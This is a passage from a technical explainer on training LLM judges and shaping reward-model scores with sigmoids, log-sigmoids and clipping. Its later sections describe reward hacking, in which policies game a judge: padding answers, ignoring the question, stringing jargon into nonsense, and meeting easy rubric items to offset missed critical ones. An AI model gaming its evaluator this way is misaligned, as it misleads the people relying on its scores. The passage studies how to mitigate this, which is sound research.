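Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, used DPO more narrowly, to remove bias. They changed the order, length or format of the answers without changing their meaning, then paired a judgment unaffected by the change with one affected by it. They trained the judge with SFT, then DPO, then the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, which rewarded it for giving scores to single answers that agreed with its comparisons.

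They also retrained the judge, leaving out one stage at a time. The table gives the F1 score, averaged over the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie).

| Version | PandaLM, human labels | JudgeLM | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.1 | 59.9 | 59.5 |
| Without SFT | 68.7 | 63.9 | 57.9 |
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 66.1 | 59.6 |
| Without GRPO | 69.5 | 64.0 | 59.7 |
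| All three stages | 72.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |

Leaving out DPO lowered scores by 2.1 points on the human labels and 0.7 on JudgeLM. The 8-point drop on FairJudge's own benchmark is less informative, because that benchmark comes from the same process as the training data. Each stage also used different data, so the table shows that each stage adds to the others but not which objective is best.

### DPO and scalar reward models

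A developer who only needs rankings could instead train a scalar reward model, which takes less compute to run. Ye and colleagues trained one from the same base model and preferences as Con-J. It scored 69.4 per cent on creative writing against Con-J's 72.4, 84.8 on maths against 85.0, and 69.4 on code against 70.1. Only the three-point difference on creative writing was statistically significant, and it may not justify generating a rationale for every comparison.

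The better argument for Con-J, the judge that writes rationales, is that it copied fewer of the flaws in its training data. Ye and colleagues took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and made the correct one wordier throughout the training set, so a judge could do well on that data by always choosing the longer solution. On unaltered test pairs where the correct solution was shorter, Con-J chose it 58.7 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for a version trained without rationales. Con-J was also less affected by the bias than the scalar model. But rationales don't make up for biased data, because 58.7 per cent is still poor for a judge that normally gets 85 per cent on maths.

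### Training on the size of the error

SFT usually minimises the cross-entropy, which for a label of 5 is

loss = −log p(5)

Only the probability of the correct score appears in this formula. If a judge puts 0.6 on 5, the loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 is on 4 or on 1. Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), which Chiang and colleagues used as the starting point for *TRACT*, minimises the squared error of the expected score instead:

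loss = (expected score − label)²

The first judge has an expected score of 4.6 and a loss of 0.16. The second has an expected score of 3.4 and a loss of 2.56, sixteen times as large.

The two losses also push the scores in different ways. Cross-entropy pushes the logit of every wrong score k down by p(k) and pushes the correct one up by 1 − p(k). The squared error pushes each logit by

2 · (label − expected score) · p(k) · (k − expected score)

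Take a judge that puts 0.2 on 1, 0.2 on 4 and 0.6 on 5, so that its expected score is 4:

| Score | Probability | Push from cross-entropy | Push from squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +1.2 |

Cross-entropy treats the 4 and the 1 as equally wrong. Squared error strongly penalises the 1 but not the 4, because the 4 is no further from the label than the judge's current average.

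*TRACT* adds rationales. Its loss is the squared error plus the usual cross-entropy on the rationale and score. The final judge trains on rationales generated by an earlier version of itself. Chiang and colleagues tested several combinations on Mistral-7B, using the same questions and labels throughout, and averaged the correlations over four test sets.

| Loss | Rationales in training | Readout | Correlation |
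|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Written score | 0.488 |
| Squared error (RAFT) | None | Expected score | 0.623 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Written score | 0.557 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's own | Written score | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The judge's own | Expected score | 0.617 |
| Cross-entropy and squared error (TRACT) | The judge's own | Expected score | 0.650 |

The last three rows separate the effect of the loss from that of the readout. Switching to the expected score added 0.096, and training on the squared error added another 0.033, so about three quarters of the improvement came from changing how the score is read from the same judge.

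The squared error depends only on the average of the judge's predicted scores, so a judge that puts half its probability on 3 and half on 5 has zero error on a label of 4. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids this problem by giving the model a whole distribution to match.

This judge rates critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy, decision theory and AI safety strategy, where there is no answer key. The labels are ratings by human experts. Few came with written reasons, so there were no good rationales to imitate, and the judge gives its score directly as a digit from 0 to 9. The training target is a bell curve (a Gaussian) over the ten digits, centred on the expert's rating. If the rating corresponds to a 6 and the curve has a standard deviation of one digit, the target is about 40 per cent on 6, 24 per cent each on 5 and 7, and 5 per cent each on 4 and 8. The loss is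 the cross-entropy against this target. Predicting 7 is therefore penalised much less than predicting 1, and splitting the probability between two distant digits no longer gives a low loss. The spread also reflects the experts' own uncertainty about the exact rating.

The base model was Qwen 3.6-27B, and the readout was the expected score. Before training, the model ranked critiques almost as well without a rationale as with one. Its ranking error, a weighted measure of how often it puts two critiques in the wrong order, was 0.108 without a rationale and 0.100 when it reasoned first and averaged three attempts.

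Three epochs of training, meaning three passes through the data, reduced the error on all five ways of splitting the data into training and test sets. This closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, the researchers continued to twelve epochs:

| Ranking error on that split | Untrained | Three epochs | Twelve epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English critiques | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
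| Mandarin translations | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The twelve-epoch run used 262 critiques, down from 343 in the three-epoch run, because the researchers set some aside for validation. Halving the error with so few ratings is impressive, but the twelve-epoch result comes from a single split.

Most of the improvement was on bad critiques. In one test split, experts had rated 58 model-written critiques 0.1 or lower out of 1. The untrained judge gave 29 per cent of these at least 0.9, and the trained judge scored none of them that high. The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so memorised wording is an unlikely explanation. Rewording can preserve other superficial cues, though, so the judge might still have simply learned to distrust the style of model-written text.

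The experiment shows that a small set of expert ratings can greatly improve a judge's rankings, but the choice of loss may not be the reason. The experiment doesn't compare the bell curve with ordinary cross-entropy, squared error or DPO. *TRACT* doesn't have a DPO baseline either.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning samples new judgments throughout training, while DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the developer has to decide which judgments to reward. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes two common choices. RM-R1 and one version of J1, both judge models from 2025, read the two answers together and earn 1 point for naming the one that people preferred. Another version of J1 scores each answer separately and earns the point if the preferred answer gets the higher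 score.

Feng and colleagues found that such rewards often gave unstable results and frequently did worse than an ordinary scalar reward model. They blame the equal weight that the rewards give to every pair, so that training keeps working on pairs the judge already gets right. Their own method, BTPO, restores the weighting of the Bradley-Terry model. The judge writes its thoughts about each answer, and its score is then the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is good. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the average scores of the preferred and the other answer over several sampled thoughts, then

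probability of the right preference = p⁺ / (p⁺ + p⁻)

This is the sigmoid of log p⁺ − log p⁻, so it has the Bradley-Terry form. The pair's weight in training is the probability of the wrong preference, p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻), much as in DPO.

Suppose two thoughts about the preferred answer lead to scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two about the other answer lead to 0.6 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so the judge has the right preference with probability 0.6, and the pair's weight is 0.4. Each answer's two thoughts split that weight in proportion to their scores, which gives shares of 0.30 and 0.10 for both answers. These shares are rewards for thoughts about the preferred answer and penalties for thoughts about the other. The thought that led to a score of 0.6 for the worse answer is therefore penalised three times as much as the one that led to 0.2. Feng and colleagues report that BTPO consistently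 beat the simpler rewards on preference datasets covering helpfulness and safety, instruction following and maths.

These methods learn from preferences. For numerical labels, Zhang and colleagues combined reinforcement learning with regression in *REAL*. The judge writes several rationales for an answer, and each earns

reward = −(expected score − label)² + log p(label)

where both terms use the probabilities at the point where the score appears. The gradient has two parts, since the reward depends on the judge's own weights. One part makes the rationales with high rewards more likely, and the other corrects the score probabilities directly. The table gives average correlations on the four test sets that Chiang and colleagues used, with the same training data in every row. All the judges write rationales and use the expected score. (RAFT here includes GPT-4's rationales, unlike the version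 in the *TRACT* comparison.)

| Training | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.556 | 0.619 | 0.626 |
| TRACT | 0.632 | 0.631 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for an exact match | 0.641 | 0.632 | not tested |
| REAL | 0.679 | 0.670 | 0.710 |

An exact-match reward added almost nothing to the Mistral judge, which had already been trained with TRACT. Zhang and colleagues also tried the squared error of the written score, which penalises larger misses more, and got only 0.634. By this stage, many of the sampled judgments already give the right score, so they all earn the same reward under either method and the judge can't learn which was better. *REAL* can distinguish them because it uses the judge's probabilities, which also supplied the useful information in the readout. If the label is 5 and two rationales lead to expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70,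 the squared errors are 0.0001 and 0.09, although the written score is 5 in both.

Most of the gain also came from the rationales. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the direct correction of the score, the Mistral judge still reached a correlation of 0.673. However, the method needs a lot of sampling. With 4 rationales for each answer instead of 16, the correlation was 0.637, barely better than TRACT. The method also needs a good starting point. A run that skipped TRACT reached only 0.588.

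The improvement was on unfamiliar material. On Feedback Bench, which resembles the training data, *REAL* did slightly worse than TRACT with both smaller models.

The main baselines in *REAL* don't include DPO. The closest thing to a comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning comes from Sun and colleagues, who list J1's published results beside those of their own judge, DeCert. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of J1 scored 73.4 per cent on RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, while the Llama version of DeCert scored 67.0. On the harder JudgeBench, they scored 42.0 and 42.6 respectively. The two judges had different training data, so the training objective may not explain the gap on RM-Bench.

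### Judging the critique as well as the verdict

None of the rewards or labels so far measures the quality of a rationale, so a judge's verdicts can become more accurate while its rationales support them less consistently. This happened to Con-J as its training set grew from 2,000 to 64,000 pairs, even though GPT-4o rated its rationales as more correct. In one example, soldiers build 350 metres of a 2,000-metre line on each of the first three days, and the question is how much they must build on each of the last two. Con-J called the first answer, 700 metres, accurate, but then chose the second, 475 metres, which is correct.

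Ye and colleagues suspect that labels for the verdict alone improve verdicts faster than they improve reasoning. Con-J was right only 59.9 per cent of the time when its rationale and verdict fit together poorly, so a mismatch is a useful sign that the verdict needs checking by hand.

DeCert builds the quality of the rationale into the preference pairs. Language models grade each rationale from 0 to 1 on three things: whether its claims are true and follow from one another (soundness), whether it deals with the issues that matter (coverage), and whether its findings support the verdict (decision support). The overall quality Q is the cube root of their product, so a zero on any of them gives a zero overall. The judgment's total score is

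total = (O + 0.5 · Q) / 1.5

where O is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A correct verdict always scores at least 0.67 and a wrong one at most 0.33, so a good argument can't rescue a wrong verdict. If all eight sampled verdicts are correct, the best and worst rationales still form a pair, provided that their quality differs by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 pairs came from such cases, which would otherwise have taught the judge nothing.

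In one of these pairs, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. The first answer, 6.62 hours, is correct, and the second is about five minutes. Both judgments favoured the first answer, but one called "about 5 minutes" factually correct and mainly criticised the presentation. That judgment scored 0.232 for soundness and 0.5 for coverage, giving a quality of 0.49. The other judgment, which identified the conversion error, had a quality of 0.98.

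Sun and colleagues compared DeCert with judges trained on the same source data using only whether the verdict was correct. DeCert raised RM-Bench accuracy from 63.3 to 67.0 per cent with Llama and from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent with Qwen, and JudgeBench accuracy by 3.5 and 3.7 points respectively. The rationales also matched human checklists better, scoring 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the rationale pairs and 0.262 after training with them.

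The coverage score relies on a list of important issues drawn up by GPT-4o-mini, which included only 29 per cent of the issues that human annotators had identified. A rationale can therefore get full marks for coverage and still miss something important, which would be a serious weakness in a judge of medical advice.

### Which objective suits which job?

For ranking answers, SFT followed by DPO has the best support from controlled comparisons. A scalar reward model is a reasonable choice if speed matters more than a few points of accuracy and nobody needs written reasons for the scores. Reinforcement learning may do better still, but that needs to be tested on the same model and preferences.

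For absolute scores, the evidence favours training on the numerical error and reading out the expected score, with *REAL* as an option for developers who have enough compute for the sampling. DPO after SFT has done little to improve single ratings. *REAL* only reduced the Mistral judge's average error from 0.81 to 0.70 points on a five-point scale, so the judge's individual scores are still rough.

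Comparing results across papers doesn't establish whether DPO is better for absolute scores. The 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge has a correlation of 0.71 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.62 for *REAL* on Qwen3-8B, but SFR-Judge had far more training data and the test conditions differ. For example, an older judge, Prometheus-2-7B, gets 0.46 on MT-Bench in the SFR-Judge paper and 0.52 in the *REAL* paper. A controlled comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Trivedi et al., Chiang et al. and Zhang et al. all trained on the Feedback Collection.

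DPO is the natural choice for training written critiques, because it can compare two rationales that lead to the same score, whereas a loss on the score alone can't. The pairs have to reflect the quality of the rationale, as DeCert's do. A developer who needs both good critiques and accurate scores could train with DPO first and then on the numerical error. FairJudge comes close to this, since its final stage gives a reward of 2 for an exactly correct score, 1 for a score that is one point off and 0 for anything further away. But Yang and colleagues tested that stage mainly on verdicts, so its effect on score accuracy is unknown.

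## What does a sigmoid do to a score?

Developers often pass a judge's raw score through a sigmoid, for three different reasons. The Bradley-Terry model uses the sigmoid to turn the difference between two scores into a preference probability. In reinforcement learning, the sigmoid keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so no single answer can receive an enormous reward. A developer with labelled answers can also fit a sigmoid that maps raw scores to calibrated probabilities. All three uses share the same formula, but an argument for one doesn't justify the others.

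For preferences, the sigmoid follows from an assumption about how people disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) supposes that every answer has a true value, and that each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias and picks whichever answer seems better. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then the share of annotators who prefer A to B is exactly σ(a − b), where a and b are the true values of A and B. If the difference follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model, whose curve is very similar. The sigmoid became standard because it fitted data better and made the mathematics easier.

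There is no similar justification for using the sigmoid to limit rewards, and other bounded functions might work just as well. A number between 0 and 1 is also not necessarily a probability. For example, Schmidt and colleagues put single scores through a sigmoid, and the results were badly calibrated before fitting.

### Steep in the middle, flat at the ends

If s = σ(x), the slope of the sigmoid at x is

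slope = s · (1 − s)

| Raw score | After the sigmoid | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |

Raising an answer's raw score from 0 to 2 increases the sigmoid's output by 0.38, but raising it from 5 to 7 adds only 0.006. The curve flattens equally at both ends, which is called saturation, so going from −7 to −5 also adds only 0.006.

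Dividing the score by a temperature T before applying the sigmoid, as in σ(x/T), controls how soon the curve flattens. With T at 4, going from 5 to 7 gains 0.075 and going from 0 to 2 gains 0.12, so the two improvements count more equally. At a very high temperature the curve is almost a straight line, and at a very low one it is almost a step from 0 to 1, like a yes-or-no verdict. In the Bradley-Terry model, the temperature grows with the size of the annotators' biases, so the more they disagree, the closer the predicted preferences are to an even split for a given score difference.

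### Why the score needs a reference point

A sigmoid's output depends on where zero is, and a Bradley-Terry reward model has no natural zero. The scores of 3.0 and 1.6 in the earlier example become 0.95 and 0.83 after a sigmoid. If the model had added 100 to both scores, the sigmoid would turn both into almost exactly 1.

The remedy is to centre the score, by subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same question:

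σ( score − reference score )

If the reference answer is the one that scored 1.6, the better answer gets σ(1.4), or 0.80, with or without the extra 100. This is also the predicted probability that people would prefer that answer to the reference. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as the reward, a method called Preference as Reward. With several reference answers, the method applies the sigmoid to each score difference and averages the results, though one reference worked about as well as ten.

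*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) addresses the lack of a fixed zero during reward model training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores. This pulls the average reward towards zero. A sigmoid output of 0.5 then corresponds roughly to an average training answer, which may not be good enough for the question at hand.

### When squashing changes nothing

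The sigmoid is an increasing function, so it doesn't change the order of two scores. A developer who uses a single score to pick the best of N answers, or to label one answer as chosen and another as rejected, gets the same result with or without it. Sun and colleagues make the same point about any transformation that keeps the order. The one exception is when rounding creates ties. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the sigmoid of any score above about 6.2 rounds to exactly 1.

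The sigmoid matters when a method uses the size of the difference between two scores. Suppose a developer keeps only preference pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.1 after the sigmoid. A pair with raw scores of 0 and 2 passes, and a pair with 5 and 7 fails. If the developer instead weights each pair's loss by this difference, the first pair counts about 66 times as much as the second.

Rewards are affected too. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages an answer. Here it is for a group of four:

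| Raw score | Advantage from raw scores | Advantage after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.30 | −1.69 |
| 2 | −0.56 | +0.18 |
| 5 | +0.56 | +0.74 |
| 7 | +1.30 | +0.76 |

With raw scores, training discourages the answer that scored 2. After the sigmoid, training encourages it slightly, and the two best answers are encouraged almost equally. The policy mostly learns to avoid the worst answer. Dividing by the standard deviation can't undo this, because it multiplies all the gaps between scores by the same factor.

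### Adding up several scores

A sigmoid can change the order of answers when a developer adds scores for different criteria. Suppose a judge gives one answer 8 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and another answer 2 for both. The raw sums are 5 and 4, so the unsafe answer wins. If the developer applies the sigmoid to each score before adding, the sums are 1.05 and 1.76, and the unsafe answer loses. The sigmoid turns the 8 into about 1.00 and each 2 into about 0.88, so the 8 no longer makes up for the −3.

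A sum of sigmoids has a blind spot of its own, as the last two columns of this table show:

| Way of combining | 8 and −3 | 2 and 2 | 3 and −10 | −1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw scores | 5 | 4 | −7 | −2 |
| Sum of sigmoids | 1.05 | 1.76 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −3.05 | −0.25 | −10.05 | −2.63 |

An answer with a disastrous −10 for safety beats one that is slightly below par on both criteria, because the sigmoid takes away at most one point for any failure. The logarithm of the sigmoid has no lower limit, so it takes away about ten points for the −10.

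The sigmoid can't help if the criteria are yes-or-no verdicts, as in the bicarbonate rubric. It only replaces 0 and 1 with two other numbers, so the weighted totals keep their order. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that an answer can miss a critical criterion in such a rubric and recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe how very different answers then get the same total in training, and the policy drifts towards whatever is easiest to score on. A developer can instead group the yes-or-no criteria that must all hold and give credit only when they all do.

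Equal weights also don't give criteria equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, measured each criterion's influence as the gap between a judge's average score for answers that meet it and for answers that don't. A judge that is very sure about formatting and hesitant about accuracy gives formatting more influence. When they used true labels to rescale the scores so that every gap was equal, the rankings got worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent on one dataset. One reason is that a gap is often small because the judge can hardly tell whether an answer meets the criterion, so enlarging it also amplifies the noise in the scores.

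### The log-sigmoid as a reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived the log-sigmoid from a definition of what training should achieve. Suppose every answer is either good or not. The policy should write what the reference model would write if we kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, this means multiplying the reference model's probability for each answer by the chance that the answer is good:

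target(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) · P(good | x,y)^(1/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the exponent 1/β sets how strongly training favours good answers. The ideal policy from the derivation of DPO has the same form:

best(y|x) ∝ ref(y|x) · exp( reward / β )

The two are identical if

reward = log P(good | x,y)

It remains to get P(good) from the reward model. If the model learned from single answers with labels of good or bad, σ(score) estimates that probability directly. A Bradley-Terry model learned only from comparisons, so Wang and colleagues call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. The reward is then

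reward = log σ( r(x,y) − r(x,reference) )

The slope of this function is 1 − σ(centred score). It is almost 1 far below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, 0.12 two points above it and 0.007 five points above it. A bad answer therefore gains nearly the full value of any improvement, unlike under the plain sigmoid, while a good answer gains less and less as its score rises.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent. With β at 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10, while the log-sigmoid multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues argue that people would hardly notice the difference between the two answers if the reference is already good, and that a learned reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

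The sum of several log-sigmoids behaves like a logical "and". If the judgments on different criteria are independent for a given answer, the chance that the answer is good on all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of the log-sigmoids. Suppose one answer has a 90 per cent chance of being good on each of two criteria, and another has chances of 45 and 99 per cent. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. Their chances of being good on both criteria are 81 and 45 per cent, so training on the sum of log-sigmoids multiplies the probability of the first answer relative to the second by 1.8.

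Independence is a strong assumption for a long rubric, where several items may test nearly the same thing. If three items test for the same flaw, adding their scores counts that flaw three times.

### Testing it on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid on two sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They trained a small reward model on half of each set and used the other half to train the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

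For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". A refusal is no use as a standard of helpfulness, so the reference there was an estimate of the score that would beat 85 per cent of the untrained policy's answers to each question. Two extra models predicted the average and spread of the answers' scores from the question alone. If the reference is too low, almost every answer is on the flat part of the curve and training stalls early. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and has no effect.

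Training with the log-sigmoid improved both helpfulness and harmlessness more than training with the raw reward, however far the policy was allowed to move from its starting point. Evaluations with two outside models both showed this, although one of those models was trained on the same preference data as the reward model and could share its flaws. The policy trained with the log-sigmoid produced fewer answers with very low or suspiciously high scores. It also formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, both shortcuts that the raw reward had encouraged.

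The transformation needed both the reference score and the log-sigmoid. Subtracting the reference score alone made no difference, because a constant for each question doesn't affect the ideal policy. Using the log-sigmoid without a reference score did worse than using the raw reward.

They then trained for helpfulness and harmlessness at once, counting an answer as a win if it beat the untrained policy's median on both. The sum of log-sigmoids produced more wins than the best weighted sum of raw scores, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-N selection from up to 191 answers. Best-of-N involves no training, so the gain there probably comes from the "and" effect rather than from less reward hacking. The log-sigmoid policies also had more balanced scores, while raw sums often produced answers that did well on one goal and poorly on the other.

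Later results are more mixed. Fu and colleagues found that using the log-sigmoid with a single reward model didn't stop the policy from gaming that model. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) proposed a function from economics that never goes flat. In the version the paper uses, a score x points above a threshold becomes log(1 + x), and a score below the threshold counts double. Five points above the threshold, the slope is still 0.17, about 25 times that of the log-sigmoid.

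They applied the function only to the harmlessness score and added the raw helpfulness score. Excluding ties, an automated judge preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the sum of the two raw scores in 75 per cent of verdicts on harmlessness and 52 per cent on helpfulness. They set the threshold at 0 for every question, the kind of fixed reference that had failed for Wang and colleagues. A function that flattens slowly may be less sensitive to a badly placed threshold, but none of these studies compares the two functions directly.

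### What saturation costs

Many judge scores are already at the ends of the curve. Fan and colleagues had Mistral-7B and Qwen3.6-27B answer yes or no for each criterion of a rubric and took the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no" as the raw score. After the sigmoid, between 57 and 94 per cent of the scores were above 0.98 or below 0.02, depending on the judge and dataset. The table shows how often the average over all criteria put a whole group of answers in the right order. (Another model supplied the true labels for RubricHub-6.)

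| Scores averaged | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| After the sigmoid | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Raw scores | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Adaptive clipping | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Sigmoid scores did far better than bare verdicts, because even a difference in the third decimal place breaks a tie, but they did no better than raw scores overall. When nearly every sigmoid score is close to 0 or 1, their average is close to the proportion of "yes" verdicts. When that proportion put two answers in the wrong order, the sigmoid corrected the mistake at most 15 per cent of the time.

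Changing the temperature helped only a little. At a temperature of 32, the results were almost the same as with raw scores, as expected, because the sigmoid is then nearly a straight line.

Small differences between scores are a bigger problem in training than in ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that training is slow if the reward barely separates the answers a policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows with the inverse cube root of the reward's variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes that minimum ten times as long, other things being equal.

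To test this, they shrank the gaps between answers in the reward that served as the ground truth, without changing the answers' order. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on this version improved more slowly than policies trained on learned reward models, even though those models put only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own answer pairs in the right order. They trained with RLOO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the spread of each group's rewards, so small gaps stayed small. With enough training, though, the less accurate rewards can start to make the policy worse.

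Flattening the top scores matters only if the differences between them are real. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that training depends most on telling very good answers apart, and the sigmoid is flattest for those answers. But Fu and colleagues found that their reward model's preference probabilities tracked an outside judge's verdicts only up to about 0.8. Above that, flattening the curve mostly removes noise. A developer with a more reliable judge can choose a stronger reference answer, which moves the steep part of the curve to higher scores. With a reference score of 6 instead of 0, the answers at 5 and 7 get 0.27 and 0.73.

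### Tanh, clipping and min-max scaling

The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, is the sigmoid in another form:

tanh(x) = 2 · σ(2x) − 1

Tanh runs from −1 to 1 and flattens twice as fast as a sigmoid. GRPO's normalisation cancels the difference in range, so training on tanh is the same as training on a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.5, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

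Clipping leaves scores unchanged inside a range and replaces anything outside it with the nearest limit. Two answers above the upper limit therefore tie, whereas the sigmoid would still order them, so the choice of range is important. In the adaptive clipping in the table, Fan and colleagues set the range separately for each group of answers. They split the group's scores into a low and a high cluster and clip to the range between the two medians. Capping only the high scores put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in the right order, compared with 1,007 for clipping at both ends, so most of the benefit came from stopping one very high score from outweighing everything else.

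Min-max scaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1:

scaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This mapping is linear, so it keeps the relative size of every gap. For a single score within one GRPO group it changes nothing, because GRPO rescales the rewards anyway. Its weakness is that an outlier can squeeze the other scores together. For example, scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 become 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 1.

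Rescaling is more useful before adding different kinds of scores. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which trains image generators on a preference score and a checklist, standardises each score within its group before adding them, because the score with the widest spread would otherwise dominate the sum. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking recommendations, uses min-max scaling and then takes a weighted geometric mean. Like the sum of log-sigmoids, this makes it hard to offset a low score on one criterion with a high score on another. But min-max scaling always stretches a group's scores to the full range, so if every answer scores between 4.0 and 4.1 for safety, the one at 4.0 still looks like a failure.

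## Does bounding the reward stop a model from gaming the judge?

Bounding the reward makes training steadier and slows gaming, but a policy can still learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. The usual sign is over-optimisation, in which the judge's score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality falls. Fu and colleagues describe a policy trained on raw rewards that was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. It wrote at length about beaches, spas and snorkelling without comparing the prices. Another policy, asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, strung technical terms together into nonsense.

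### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues proposed Preference as Reward in February 2025. The method computes the reward by subtracting a reference answer's score from an answer's score and applying a sigmoid to the difference. The reference answer comes from the policy before reinforcement learning. The method follows two principles: the reward should be bounded, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off.

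Limits on the reward are meant to protect the critic, a second model that PPO trains alongside the policy. At each token, the critic predicts how much reward is still to come, and the policy learns from the gap between that prediction and the actual reward. The critic is trained to minimise a squared error, so a few very large rewards can dominate its training. Its predictions then get worse, and the policy makes large updates in bad directions.

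The argument for levelling off the reward is that low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. At the start of training, new answers score about the same as the reference. The sigmoid is steepest at that point, so the policy learns quickly. As its scores rise, the curve flattens and the policy gains less from raising them further.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the variance of what the critic has to predict. This quantity, the return, is the sum of all later rewards, with each one multiplied by a factor γ for every token of delay. If the reward at every token is between −1 and 1, the return can't be larger in size than 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ). A quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so

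variance of the return ≤ 1 / (1 − γ)²

The experiments used a γ of 0.999, which puts the limit at 1,000,000, far too high to matter in practice. A simpler and better argument is that the sigmoid reward arrives only once, at the end of the answer, and is between 0 and 1, so its own variance is at most 0.25. But this is true of any reward between 0 and 1, so it doesn't favour the sigmoid over a straight line.

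### The experiment with Gemma2-2B

The main experiment fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, trained a scalar reward model on about 33,000 preference pairs, and then trained the policy with PPO for one epoch. The reward model picked the preferred answer about 70 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy's AlpacaEval answers with the starting model's and graded each policy's MT-Bench answers.

| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench score | Average length |
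|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped near the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| Five reward models, weights averaged | 60.7% | 4.73 | 1,073 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid (Preference as Reward) | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

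The policy trained on the raw reward lost nearly every comparison with the model it had started from. However, the table shows each policy after a full epoch, by which time the raw-reward policy had long been getting worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little for the best checkpoint of a run, so a developer who tests checkpoints regularly would gain much less than the table suggests. The sigmoid mainly helps by keeping the policy good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. The reward also levels off during this period, which gives a practical signal to stop.

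The penalty for moving away from the reference model was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In separate runs on the raw reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. The sigmoid squeezes a reward that can reach 5 into the range from 0 to 1, which makes the same penalty larger relative to the reward. Part of the sigmoid's advantage may therefore come from this stronger relative penalty.

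### Is it the limit or the shape?

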